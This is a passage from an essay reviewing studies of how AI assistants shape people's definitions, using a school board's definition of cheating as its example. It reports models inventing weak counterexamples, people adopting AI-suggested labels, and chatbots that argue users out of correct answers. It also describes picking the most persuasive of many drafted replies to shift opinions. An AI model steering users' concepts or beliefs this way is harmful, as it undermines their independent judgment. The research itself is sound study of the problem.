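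When a draft is open to challenge, people can correct a leaning without knowing about it. A teacher who objects that the draft punishes a student for translating her own essay doesn't need to know why the assistant wrote it that way. But people can't object that a draft omits a case nobody has thought of, so it helps to publish a rival draft. People also may not object even when they can, just as those in the study by Röttger and colleagues mostly left the assistant's version of their opinion unedited.

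It also matters whose knowledge and consent the tests cover. The chair might know about the assistant's leanings and approve of them, while the student who writes in Spanish has no say in a rule that could get her suspended. In *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, Kitsik recommends what she calls participatory conceptual engineering, which means improving shared language through rational discussion with broad participation. In a school, teachers and students could question the draft before the board votes.

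For a public rule like this one, contestability is probably the most important test, because most of the people it affects never used the assistant. Someone refining a concept for her own use may have nobody to challenge her, so she has to rely more on whether she would endorse the assistant's influence.

### How much does "unavoidable" excuse?

A critic could say that calling influence unavoidable excuses too much. Every doctor has to phrase the odds somehow, but that doesn't justify choosing the wording that will frighten a patient into an operation. Similarly, a company could excuse leaving a large, correctable bias in place by saying that all assistants have some bias.

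Some of the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested pushed their own side much harder than others, and a simple instruction sharply reduced sycophancy in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Much of an assistant's influence on a definition may therefore be avoidable.

Some influences are also easier to reverse than others. The board can amend its policy next month, but a suspension may stay on a student's record. Changes in how people ordinarily think may be harder still to undo. Kitsik cites philosophers who argue that we have limited conscious control over which concepts we use, so an old concept can keep guiding our inferences after we decide to replace it. The same may be true of a concept someone picked up from an assistant. If Cappelen is right that we have little control over what words mean, nobody can promise to restore a word's earlier meaning.

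People who think some influence is unavoidable can accept all of this. They don't claim that any particular amount is unavoidable, and a developer who could easily reduce a leaning has no excuse for keeping it. They can also say that influences should face more scrutiny beforehand when they are larger or harder to reverse. The chair can delete a suggested adjective, but a rule that leads to suspensions should face objections before it takes effect. A developer should need outside approval before it tries to change the prototypes of millions of people.

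This is a good reply, but it depends on being able to tell large influences from small ones, which few studies have tried to do for definitions.

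## Are an assistant's counterexamples any good?

Colleagues can correct a published draft only if somebody finds its faults. An assistant can offer twenty counterexamples before the chair has thought of one, and people who hope this will make definitions testable assume that a good share of them expose real faults. The best evidence so far is discouraging. In Drucker and Mahowald's *The Counterexample Game*, human raters rejected about two-thirds of the counterexamples they saw from what was then a leading model. In longer runs, models that revised definitions to answer such objections made them nearly nine times as long, with little gain in accuracy. The study concerns definitions directly, but no human revised them.

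### Models on both sides

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one player defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first revises the definition. Drucker and Mahowald had language models play both roles for ten nouns and ten verbs, including "game", "neighbor", "accuse" and "cheat". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short definition to start each game. For "friend" it was "A person you like who also likes you." In each round, one copy of a model described a realistic scenario that the definition would get wrong, and another copy revised the definition to handle it.

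In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, with six chains for each of the 20 concepts, or 6,000 rounds in total. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds, again with six chains per concept, or 1,200 rounds in total. In half the chains the models saw every earlier round, and in the other half they saw only the current definition, but this made almost no difference to the quality of the counterexamples.

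Opus 4.5 also judged the counterexamples. It counted one as invalid if the definition already handled the case correctly, or if the scenario was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. Five humans (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) applied the same standard to 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from.

The five human judges accepted 32 percent of the 60 items on average, and Opus accepted 60 percent. Of the 300 human verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those the human rejected an item that Opus had accepted. The rest of the table follows from the acceptance rates.

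| | Human accepted | Human rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

A human agreed with 90 percent of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but only 47 percent of its acceptances. So the chair could ask her assistant to check its own counterexamples and drop those it rejected. She would lose few good ones, but could still expect about half of the rest to be bad.

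The humans also disagreed with one another. A typical pair gave the same verdict on about 68 percent of the items, but two people who each accepted 32 percent at random would agree 56 percent of the time (0.32² + 0.68²). Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of humans and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. By that measure, the model's judgment was no more erratic than a philosopher's. But random disagreement doesn't explain a split of 96 to 12. Opus and the humans largely agreed on which counterexamples were better, but Opus accepted far more of the weak ones.

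### Fifty rounds later

The first counterexample in a chain was usually the best. Opus judged 69 percent of its own opening counterexamples valid, but only 17 to 30 percent of those from the sixth round onward. In the mixed chains, the valid share fell from 48 percent at the start to 9 percent at the end of the 50 rounds. These figures are probably too high, since Opus accepted about twice as many counterexamples as the humans did.

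Some decline is natural, because a definition is harder to attack once its obvious faults are gone. But the definitions' accuracy, again as rated by Opus, rose modestly for two rounds and then stopped rising. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95, and their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Many had become lists of special cases, although the instructions forbade merely listing exceptions.

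The instructions may have contributed to this, because they called for a scenario that the definition would get wrong, whether or not one existed. A model that couldn't find a real fault could comply only by inventing one. The same would be true of the chair's assistant if she asked it for "five more counterexamples".

The results also varied by concept. Only 15 percent of Opus's counterexamples to definitions of cheating were valid, the second-lowest rate of the 20 concepts, compared with 55 percent for "neighbor". We can't tell whether the definitions of cheating were unusually good or the counterexamples unusually poor, but either way the school board's chair should have ignored about six of every seven objections.

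### Poker and make-believe

One chain started from the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. A model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player, who may not be enjoying himself. All five humans and Opus accepted this. We are much surer that poker is a game than that games must be fun, so the definition has to change. The case also suggests a repair, which is to define a game by something about the activity itself instead of the player's mood.

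A more doubtful counterexample to a definition of "game" involved children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five humans said this isn't a game, and the fifth thought it could plausibly be called one. Opus accepted the counterexample on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a game. The appeal to game theorists is weak, because they use "game" as a technical term for any situation, such as a price war, in which the results of one person's choice depend on what others choose.

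Still, Opus's verdict isn't absurd, since people do talk about games of pretend. Make-believe looks like a borderline case. Wittgenstein argued that games share no single defining feature and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Someone drafting a definition could reasonably include make-believe or leave it out, but Opus presented this choice as an error in the definition. A user who went along with it would widen her concept while believing that she had only fixed a mistake.

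Other counterexamples failed because the model misread the definition. One definition of a neighbor required "close proximity", and a model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbor might live two miles away. The humans and Opus all rejected the counterexample because two miles can be close in the country.

A disputed counterexample can still be useful if people ask why they disagree. Under one definition, to accuse someone is to say they did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three humans accepted it. Another thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition already covered her. The last pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong or saying that what they did was wrong. That ambiguity is worth fixing, and a drafter who only added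 a clause to handle the milk case would have missed it.

### Repairing what wasn't broken

A bad counterexample can steer someone by getting her to fix a fault her definition doesn't have. Suppose the chair has the narrow definition, on which a student cheats by handing in an AI tool's answers as her own and hiding this from the teacher. The assistant wrongly objects that a student could escape the rule by copying out the tool's answers by hand. They would still be the tool's answers. But the objection sounds clever, and the chair adds "or any work based on an AI tool's output". Her definition now covers a student who had an AI tool explain a type of equation, solved the problems alone and didn't mention the help. Nobody argued that this student was cheating, and the chair may not notice that she has reclassified the student.

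By Opus's own count, 36 percent of the counterexamples in its chains were valid, so about six revisions in a typical ten-round chain responded to invalid ones. The content of some definitions also kept changing. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a field, and not just know a lot about it, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. The round in which a chain stopped could therefore determine whether a well-informed person without that understanding counted as an expert.

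*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tests AI reviewers on problems with known answers. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. When it reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. It kept its answer in 15 of these cases and changed it from right to wrong in the other three. Three cases are very few, but they illustrate that a false objection does damage only when someone acts on it. A reviewer from another company rejected only one correct solution and raised the number of right answers to 64. This is some reason to get objections from a different assistant than the one that wrote the draft. However, the mixed chains in the Counterexample Game did worse than Opus alone, perhaps because they included weaker models.

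A human user can ignore a bad objection too. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people revised first answers written by models or by other people on three tasks, and their revisions never made the answers worse on average. Models doing the same tended to move the answers toward what they would have written themselves. This is a reason to let the chair make her own revisions.

It is less clear that she would resist an assistant that argues its case. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer questions in subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss some of them with an assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the students had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95 percent. Among students who never learned which answers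 were right, an assistant that had been wrong every time before talked them out of the correct answer 48 percent of the time. An assistant that had been right every time before did so 38 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Simply stating the wrong answer changed far fewer minds, so the conversation accounted for much of the effect. In another of the experiments, the last question was the one each student felt least sure about. Assistants persuaded students of the wrong answer to that question about nine times in ten, and did no better when they argued for the right one. These were questions of fact and reasoning, but someone judging a borderline case is also unsure, and nobody tells her afterward whether she got it right.

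### Would newer models do better?

The models in the Counterexample Game are no longer the best available, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. The closest evidence is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It contains 951 critiques, about half written by models, of short texts on subjects such as ethics and decision theory. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1.

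One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only describes what she believes, and it would be a fact about her even if she were wrong. Three experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The experts gave that one 0.95 or more. The bad critique is clear and targets the central claim, so it would be easy for a user to accept too.

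Newer models were generally better at judging critiques. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, and counted a mistake more heavily when experts had scored the two further apart. The error was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.080 for GPT-5. Later models have probably improved further. But a model can rank critiques correctly and still accept too many of them, which was Opus 4.5's problem in the Counterexample Game. Judging critiques is also a different skill from producing them. Weinberg (2026), *A Request from an AI*, describes an essay contest that aims to gauge the philosophical abilities of current AI systems, but an essay can be good without containing a good counterexample to a definition.

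A bigger gap in the evidence is that no pairs of humans played the game. Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers have produced better analyses of concepts over long periods, and they take the models' failure to do so as suggestive. But two philosophers producing 50 objections in a row to a definition of "neighbor" might also run out of good ones. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a colleague's counterexamples would have been better than the models', many of which were bad.

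### Why mathematics is different

AI systems have produced excellent counterexamples in mathematics. In July 2026, one found with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another, whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. Such a map never sends two nearby inputs to the same output. The conjecture said that it never sends any two inputs to the same output, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

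Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map that refutes this in three dimensions. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, nearly all the terms are zero. For the second, *xy* is −3/2, so *u* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. Tao thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map, but anyone who knows some algebra can check it in minutes. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

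The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can be checked without trusting the model that found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day the counterexample was announced. Other models' opinions were unreliable. In an informal test described in *jacobian conjecture* (2026), seven models confirmed the counterexample and five wrongly rejected it on the grounds that the determinant wasn't constant. Researchers can also build the check into the search. The system in *Learning to Disprove* (2026) proposes a counterexample and then tries to prove that it works in Lean, another proof checker. It succeeded on its first attempt for 49.8 percent of a set of test problems, compared with 25.4 percent for the best rival system.

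No calculation can settle whether something is cheating. A proof checker could confirm that a student who translates her own essay is cheating under the wide definition, but the board would still have to decide whether she really is. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI philosophy system with the same limit. It uses Lean to check formalized arguments, which can show that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that a premise about cheating is true. Pensatura also records objections to each argument, so people can at least see what they would have to judge for themselves.

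Even in mathematics, a correct counterexample can miss the point. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT models 200 conjectures picked at random from new papers. The models offered counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and left the other 75 unresolved, as the instructions allowed. The instructions also asked for each conjecture to be read in the spirit its authors intended, but some of the counterexamples seemed to refute only the wording. One, which the model itself called a "literal counterexample", was a graph, or network, with a single point and no connections. The conjecture's authors had probably never meant to include anything so trivial. New copies of the models that had produced the counterexamples reviewed them and judged that a significant portion plausibly depended on careless wording or a missing assumption. No experts checked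 these judgments.

A mathematician can dismiss such a case by adding the missing assumption, because she knows what she meant, but the chair may not yet know what she means. A literal counterexample could still be quite useful to the chair, because some students will read the rule literally and look for loopholes.

### A study that could settle it

A useful experiment could ask teachers, policy writers and philosophers to define words that matter in their work. It could randomly assign each person a human opponent, a current assistant, or the same assistant with permission to say that it can't find a counterexample. The participants would revise their definitions entirely by themselves.

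A separate panel would then judge every counterexample without knowing its source. Someone would first have to rewrite them all in one style, because Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often recognize a model's prose. The panel should discuss its disagreements before giving final verdicts. When Cooper and colleagues' raters did this, they spent seven or eight hours in meetings on at most 52 critiques, but only three large disagreements remained. Longer discussion might similarly show which counterexamples some raters had misunderstood and which are truly borderline.

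If the human opponents' counterexamples got worse as quickly as the assistant's, the game would be mainly to blame, and the lesson would be to stop after a few rounds. If the assistant's were worse but people ignored the bad ones, those would waste people's time without steering them. It would be more worrying if people revised their definitions about as often after bad counterexamples as after good ones. The researchers should then check which cases each needless revision had added to or removed from the definition. The assistant would be steering people if most of their definitions shifted in the same direction, but if some widened and others narrowed, it would only be making the definitions less reliable.

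## Do people adopt an assistant's way of sorting cases?

Even a chair who ignores bad counterexamples may accept an assistant's verdicts on ordinary cases. Suppose she gives it 200 descriptions of homework, has it mark the ones that count as cheating, and then reviews the marks. If she changes only a few, "cheating" will cover roughly the cases the assistant marked, whatever her written definition says. Experiments on sorting are therefore more relevant to definitions than experiments on opinions are. They suggest that people accept many labels from an assistant that they wouldn't have chosen alone. But the people in these experiments mostly applied categories that someone else had written, while the chair is writing her own.

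### Suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, and collected over 7,000 sets of labels. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had already written the 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

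One group worked without help. The others saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three formats: as a line of text after the excerpt, as the same line marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. People could accept or ignore any label. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| People who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions (range across the three formats) |
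|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Results were similar across the three formats, and people found the suggestions about equally helpful in each. Unanimity was highest when the labels were highlighted in advance, with all five people accepting the same 38 percent of them.

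These figures exaggerate how far a typical person moved, because a majority vote magnifies individual shifts. If five people decide independently and each accepts a suggested label 45 percent of the time, a majority will accept it 41 percent of the time. At 70 percent each, a majority will accept it 84 percent of the time. So a shift of about 25 points per person, which is still large, could produce a jump like the one in the first row. A school board that voted on each case would magnify individual shifts in the same way.

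The label "Basing decisions on data" was for excerpts in which someone gave data as a reason for their choice about vaccination. People working alone applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text applied it, with the same wording, to 19. A health official who read the second set of labels instead of the first would think that relying on data was as common a motive as wanting to get back to normal, rather than one that hardly anyone had.

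Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model and people may use the same label for different concepts. Their example is "Health Education & Support", on which GPT-4 and the unassisted crowdworkers agreed especially poorly. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved toward its version of the concept, probably without realizing that there were two.

This also makes the model look better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the labels had moved closer to the models' answers, not because the models had improved. Anyone who tests a definition as Allen did, by comparing a model's answers with an existing list, needs to know whether people made that list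 with a model's help. If they did, close agreement is weak evidence that the model shares their concept.

People who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better and, in the New York experiments, feeling more confident in their answers. They did no better on questions that checked their understanding, which people failed 11.6 percent of the time overall. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so those questions couldn't show whether anyone understood the harder excerpts better. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions apparently weren't just clicking through. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for people without suggestions, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

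### Do experts resist?

Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. These workers have no stake in the categories and may assume the suggestions are what the employer wants. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four policy experts, who analyzed interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first listed the topics in the interviews. Two worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics. They ended up with 14 and 12 topics, mostly taken from the model's list, and merged them into a list of 12. They edited the model's list mainly by combining or removing topics, and seldom added their own.

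All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these, including policing, transportation and civil society advocacy, had no equivalent in the model's list. Most of the five were rare, but civil society advocacy came up in about 16 percent of the material in the first set of interviews. A missing topic is harder to notice than a bad one. The pairs also had different members and read different interviews, so the assistant may not be the only cause of the difference between their lists.

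The second stage allowed a better comparison. Each expert labeled one new interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, using the agreed list of topics. Experts chose 44 percent of GPT-4's labels when working alone and 71 percent when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. But agreement rose from 31 to 85 percent on one interview and only from 68 to 71 percent on another, so the average over four interviews is a rough guide.

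In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) reached the more reassuring conclusion that people kept control of the interpretation. Three experienced researchers analyzed interviews about teacher education in Ghana with a custom version of ChatGPT, which proposed labels and grouped them into themes. The researchers reworded, deleted and rejected labels and added their own. When ChatGPT explained one lecturer's remarks in terms of "time and effort", a researcher had it add emotional labor and professional strain. The same researcher noticed it had paraphrased a speaker and insisted on the exact words.

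Both studies used experts, so expertise can't explain why they disagree. Chance might, since the studies had only seven participants in total. But I put more weight on the difference in what they measured. Choi and colleagues compared experts who saw suggestions with experts who didn't, while Nyaaba and colleagues recorded how people revised the suggestions and had no unassisted group.

A researcher can overrule an assistant often and still end up closer to its labels than she would have been working alone. Suppose it labels 100 passages, and she would have labeled 50 of them differently without help. If she sees its labels first and changes only 20 of those, a record of her edits will show the 20 disagreements. Detecting the other 30, where she accepted labels she would not have chosen herself, requires a comparison with her unassisted work. Nyaaba and colleagues also had participants revise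 the labels with tracked changes and then write about their decisions, which probably encouraged them to revise more.

So we don't yet know whether experts resist an assistant's suggestions better than crowdworkers do. To find out, researchers would need to give many experts and crowdworkers the same cases, with and without suggestions. The chair of a school board knows a lot about students, which should help her resist, but the experts in Choi and colleagues' study also knew a lot about their subject, policy.

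### After the suggestions stop

A person can accept an assistant's label for one case without adopting its way of sorting cases. The chair might defer to the assistant about one student who translates an essay and still judge the next student in her own way. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether an AI system's influence carries over to new cases, though their system was an image classifier rather than a chatbot.

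In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. A first group answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and a classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65 percent of the time. On each trial, a new group answered, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33 percent of trials when the classifier disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent when it agreed. People who did the task with no partner changed their answers about 4 percent of the time.

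More importantly, their first answers shifted toward "more sad", even though they gave them before seeing the classifier's answer for that set of faces. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the classifier, 56.3 percent on average while working with it, and 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. They had apparently learned its bias and applied it to new cases, so answering first didn't keep their later judgments independent. People who worked with other humans' answers didn't become more biased.

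The participants presumably meant the same thing by "sad" throughout, but they drew the line in a different place. Something similar could happen to a chair who reviews an assistant's verdicts for an afternoon. She would be better protected than the participants because she can take her time and give reasons, while someone who glimpses 12 faces has little to go on but an impression.

Glickman and Sharot also investigated why the classifier leaned further than the people it learned from. When they trained it on accurate labels but switched 3 percent of them to "more sad", it copied the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If nothing in the pictures predicts the label, the best strategy is to always guess the more common one. Borderline cases are somewhat similar, because people label them inconsistently. A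 system that learns from those labels could turn a slight majority into a firm rule, which its users could then learn. Developers train language models differently, so these results don't show whether chatbots do this.

### Are the assistant's labels worse?

People who move toward an assistant's labels may be improving their own. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels without knowing whether a human or a language model had chosen them, and preferred the human's 51.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. For several categories, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the model's labels. The coders seem to have shared a habit of applying those labels too cautiously.

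Other comparisons favored people, especially on difficult material. In *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel, 2025), experts judged labels without knowing whether a person or the AI system had produced them. For structured interviews, they found 81 percent of the human labels relevant and 76 percent of the AI system's. For a second set of interviews, about twice as long, the figures were 74 and 56 percent. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), raters generally preferred the models' labels for easy sentences and the humans' labels for complex ones. Both studies used open models that are now old, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap.

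If the pattern persists, an assistant will be least reliable on borderline cases, where a definition most needs a person's judgment. A chair who found no mistakes in a few easy cases would have little reason to trust the assistant on the rest. A defensible label can also differ from the one her board would have chosen.

### Criteria drift

People can also change their standards when nobody suggests a label, because they often work out what they want by looking at examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine software practitioners design automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but they had to grade some answers to work out their criteria.

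Participants sometimes added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. Two began by requiring every name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another had a rule against hashtags, then noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether the rule applied to the symbol or to any name that came from a hashtag. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

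The hashtag case looks like learning, since the example exposed an ambiguity already in the rule. The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to judge, because the original rule may have been needlessly strict, or the practitioners may have lowered their standards to match what the model usually produced. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting the criteria to the answers they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a grading rubric as they discover common errors.

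In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found signs of both learning and imitation. Ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten ordinary users wrote criteria for an AI system's answers, first from the request alone and again after reading three answers. Some new criteria corrected faults in the answers. One dietitian, for example, ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other criteria described features the answers already had. The experts had written no criteria about visual layout beforehand, but afterward the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian, for instance, wanted a bulleted list of foods under each recommendation.

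Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, which means fitting a standard too closely to the examples one has seen. Their results can't settle this because everyone within a field read the same answers. The dietitians may have realized that layout helps patients, or they may have come to expect bullets because they had just seen some. If the assistant's sample cases all mention whether the student disclosed using AI, the chair may make disclosure part of her definition, and she could find it just as hard to tell whether it belongs there.

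One way to limit drift is to give people criteria at the start. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built a tool called Attune that compares records such as student essays, scores them, and derives criteria from the comparisons. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it. All eight added or deleted at least one criterion, but they trusted the list quickly and rarely returned to it after their first inspection. One liked having criteria drawn from the essays, because graders without a rubric can easily be too harsh on the first few essays.

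That kind of consistency is valuable, but it may come from anchoring on the tool's list. Some participants added a criterion of their own, found that it matched none of the records, and took this as a sign that the tool's list was complete. This is weak evidence, since the criterion might matter for records outside the sample. For example, a chair who adds a rule about translation may find no translated essays among her 200 cases but still need the rule for later ones.

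### Telling learning from fitting the examples

Some changes in people's judgments are noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate several research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea was the same both times, yet the reliability of its ratings was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. One person's rating would have had to move by more than 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before anyone could be confident that their view had really changed.

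The repeated idea also served as a control. Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to fit the researchers' first ratings, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher. But ratings of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points, which could be chance. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on that idea, the improvement disappeared. The chair could likewise sort a few cases before and after a drafting session to see how much her answers changed, but she wouldn't learn why. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the ratings changed because people had become familiar with the scales, had compared the idea with the AI system's ideas, or had read something new in between.

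To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the examples. They could give one group of teachers cases of students passing off essays as their own, and another group cases of students getting help with translation and spelling. Both groups would write a definition of cheating and sort the same held-out cases. They would then exchange examples, revise their definitions and sort the held-out cases again.

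After the exchange, both groups would have seen the same examples, but in different orders. If they now sorted the held-out cases alike, their earlier differences probably came from examples they hadn't yet seen, and the new examples taught them something. If each group stayed close to its first definition, the order of the examples was still affecting the result, which would point to anchoring. A third group should work with cases collected from schools, because an assistant that wrote both sets might have left the same students out of each.

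Having people sort their earliest cases again would also help. Someone who has learned that disclosure matters should be willing to apply that standard to the students she judged first, and to say why their results changed. Her original labels may not reflect what she now thinks. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave an answer a bad grade without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

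## Can chatbots argue people into a definition?

Suggested labels and sentences influence people without arguing for anything, but an assistant can also argue openly for a definition. Chatbots are very persuasive when they argue, apparently because they make more claims than anyone could check, although open argument seems less worrying than suggestion because the chair can see it and reply. The experiments on chatbots' persuasiveness mostly measured agreement with political policies, and none had a chatbot argue for a definition. Two other experiments come closer. In one, a chatbot argued about particular cases, and in the other, participants read short arguments for revised concepts.

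### Moving the blame

In "Persuasive Definitions" (1938), the philosopher Charles L. Stevenson describes how people can win an argument by redefining a word. Many words have a descriptive meaning, which determines what they apply to, and an emotive meaning, which is the praise or blame they carry. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive one, so the praise or blame falls on different things. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French language-research laboratory ICAR, quotes his remark that such definitions usually make a word more precise "within the boundaries of its customary vagueness", so they can pass for ordinary clarification. Stevenson adds that people use them "consciously or unconsciously", so an assistant could produce one without anyone intending it.

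In Stevenson's example, two people are discussing a friend. One says he lacks culture, citing his poor education and clumsy conversation. The other replies that true culture is imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has. They may agree on every fact about him, but the second speaker has redefined "cultured" so that it praises imaginative people instead of well-read ones.

The same thing could happen with "cheating". One member of the school board says real cheating is deceiving your teacher. Another says real cheating is avoiding the work that homework is supposed to make you do. By the first definition, a student cheats if she solves every problem on paper but hides that an AI assistant typed up her solutions, but not if she hands in an essay the assistant wrote, with a note saying so. The second definition reverses both verdicts. Both speakers rely on everyone's dislike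 of cheats, and by saying "real" they present their choice of definition as a fact about cheating.

A persuasive definition can still be a good one if there are reasons to blame the students it picks out. The problem is when nobody asks for those reasons. People may also not realize that a word carries blame. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, cites experiments by Napolitano and Reuter in which ordinary speakers heard "conspiracy theory" as negative, although many philosophers insist it is best analyzed as neutral. Someone who widened the term to make classification neater would be criticizing more people than she meant to.

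### How far chatbots move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by 9.4 points in the average condition. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

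The researchers also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. The starting points in the table differ because the comparisons used different models and groups.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
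| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, leading companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Developers' own training mattered even more than this selection in one case, since two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

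Tailoring had surprisingly little effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the larger British study. Still, the chair probably wouldn't protect herself much by withholding personal details from the assistant.

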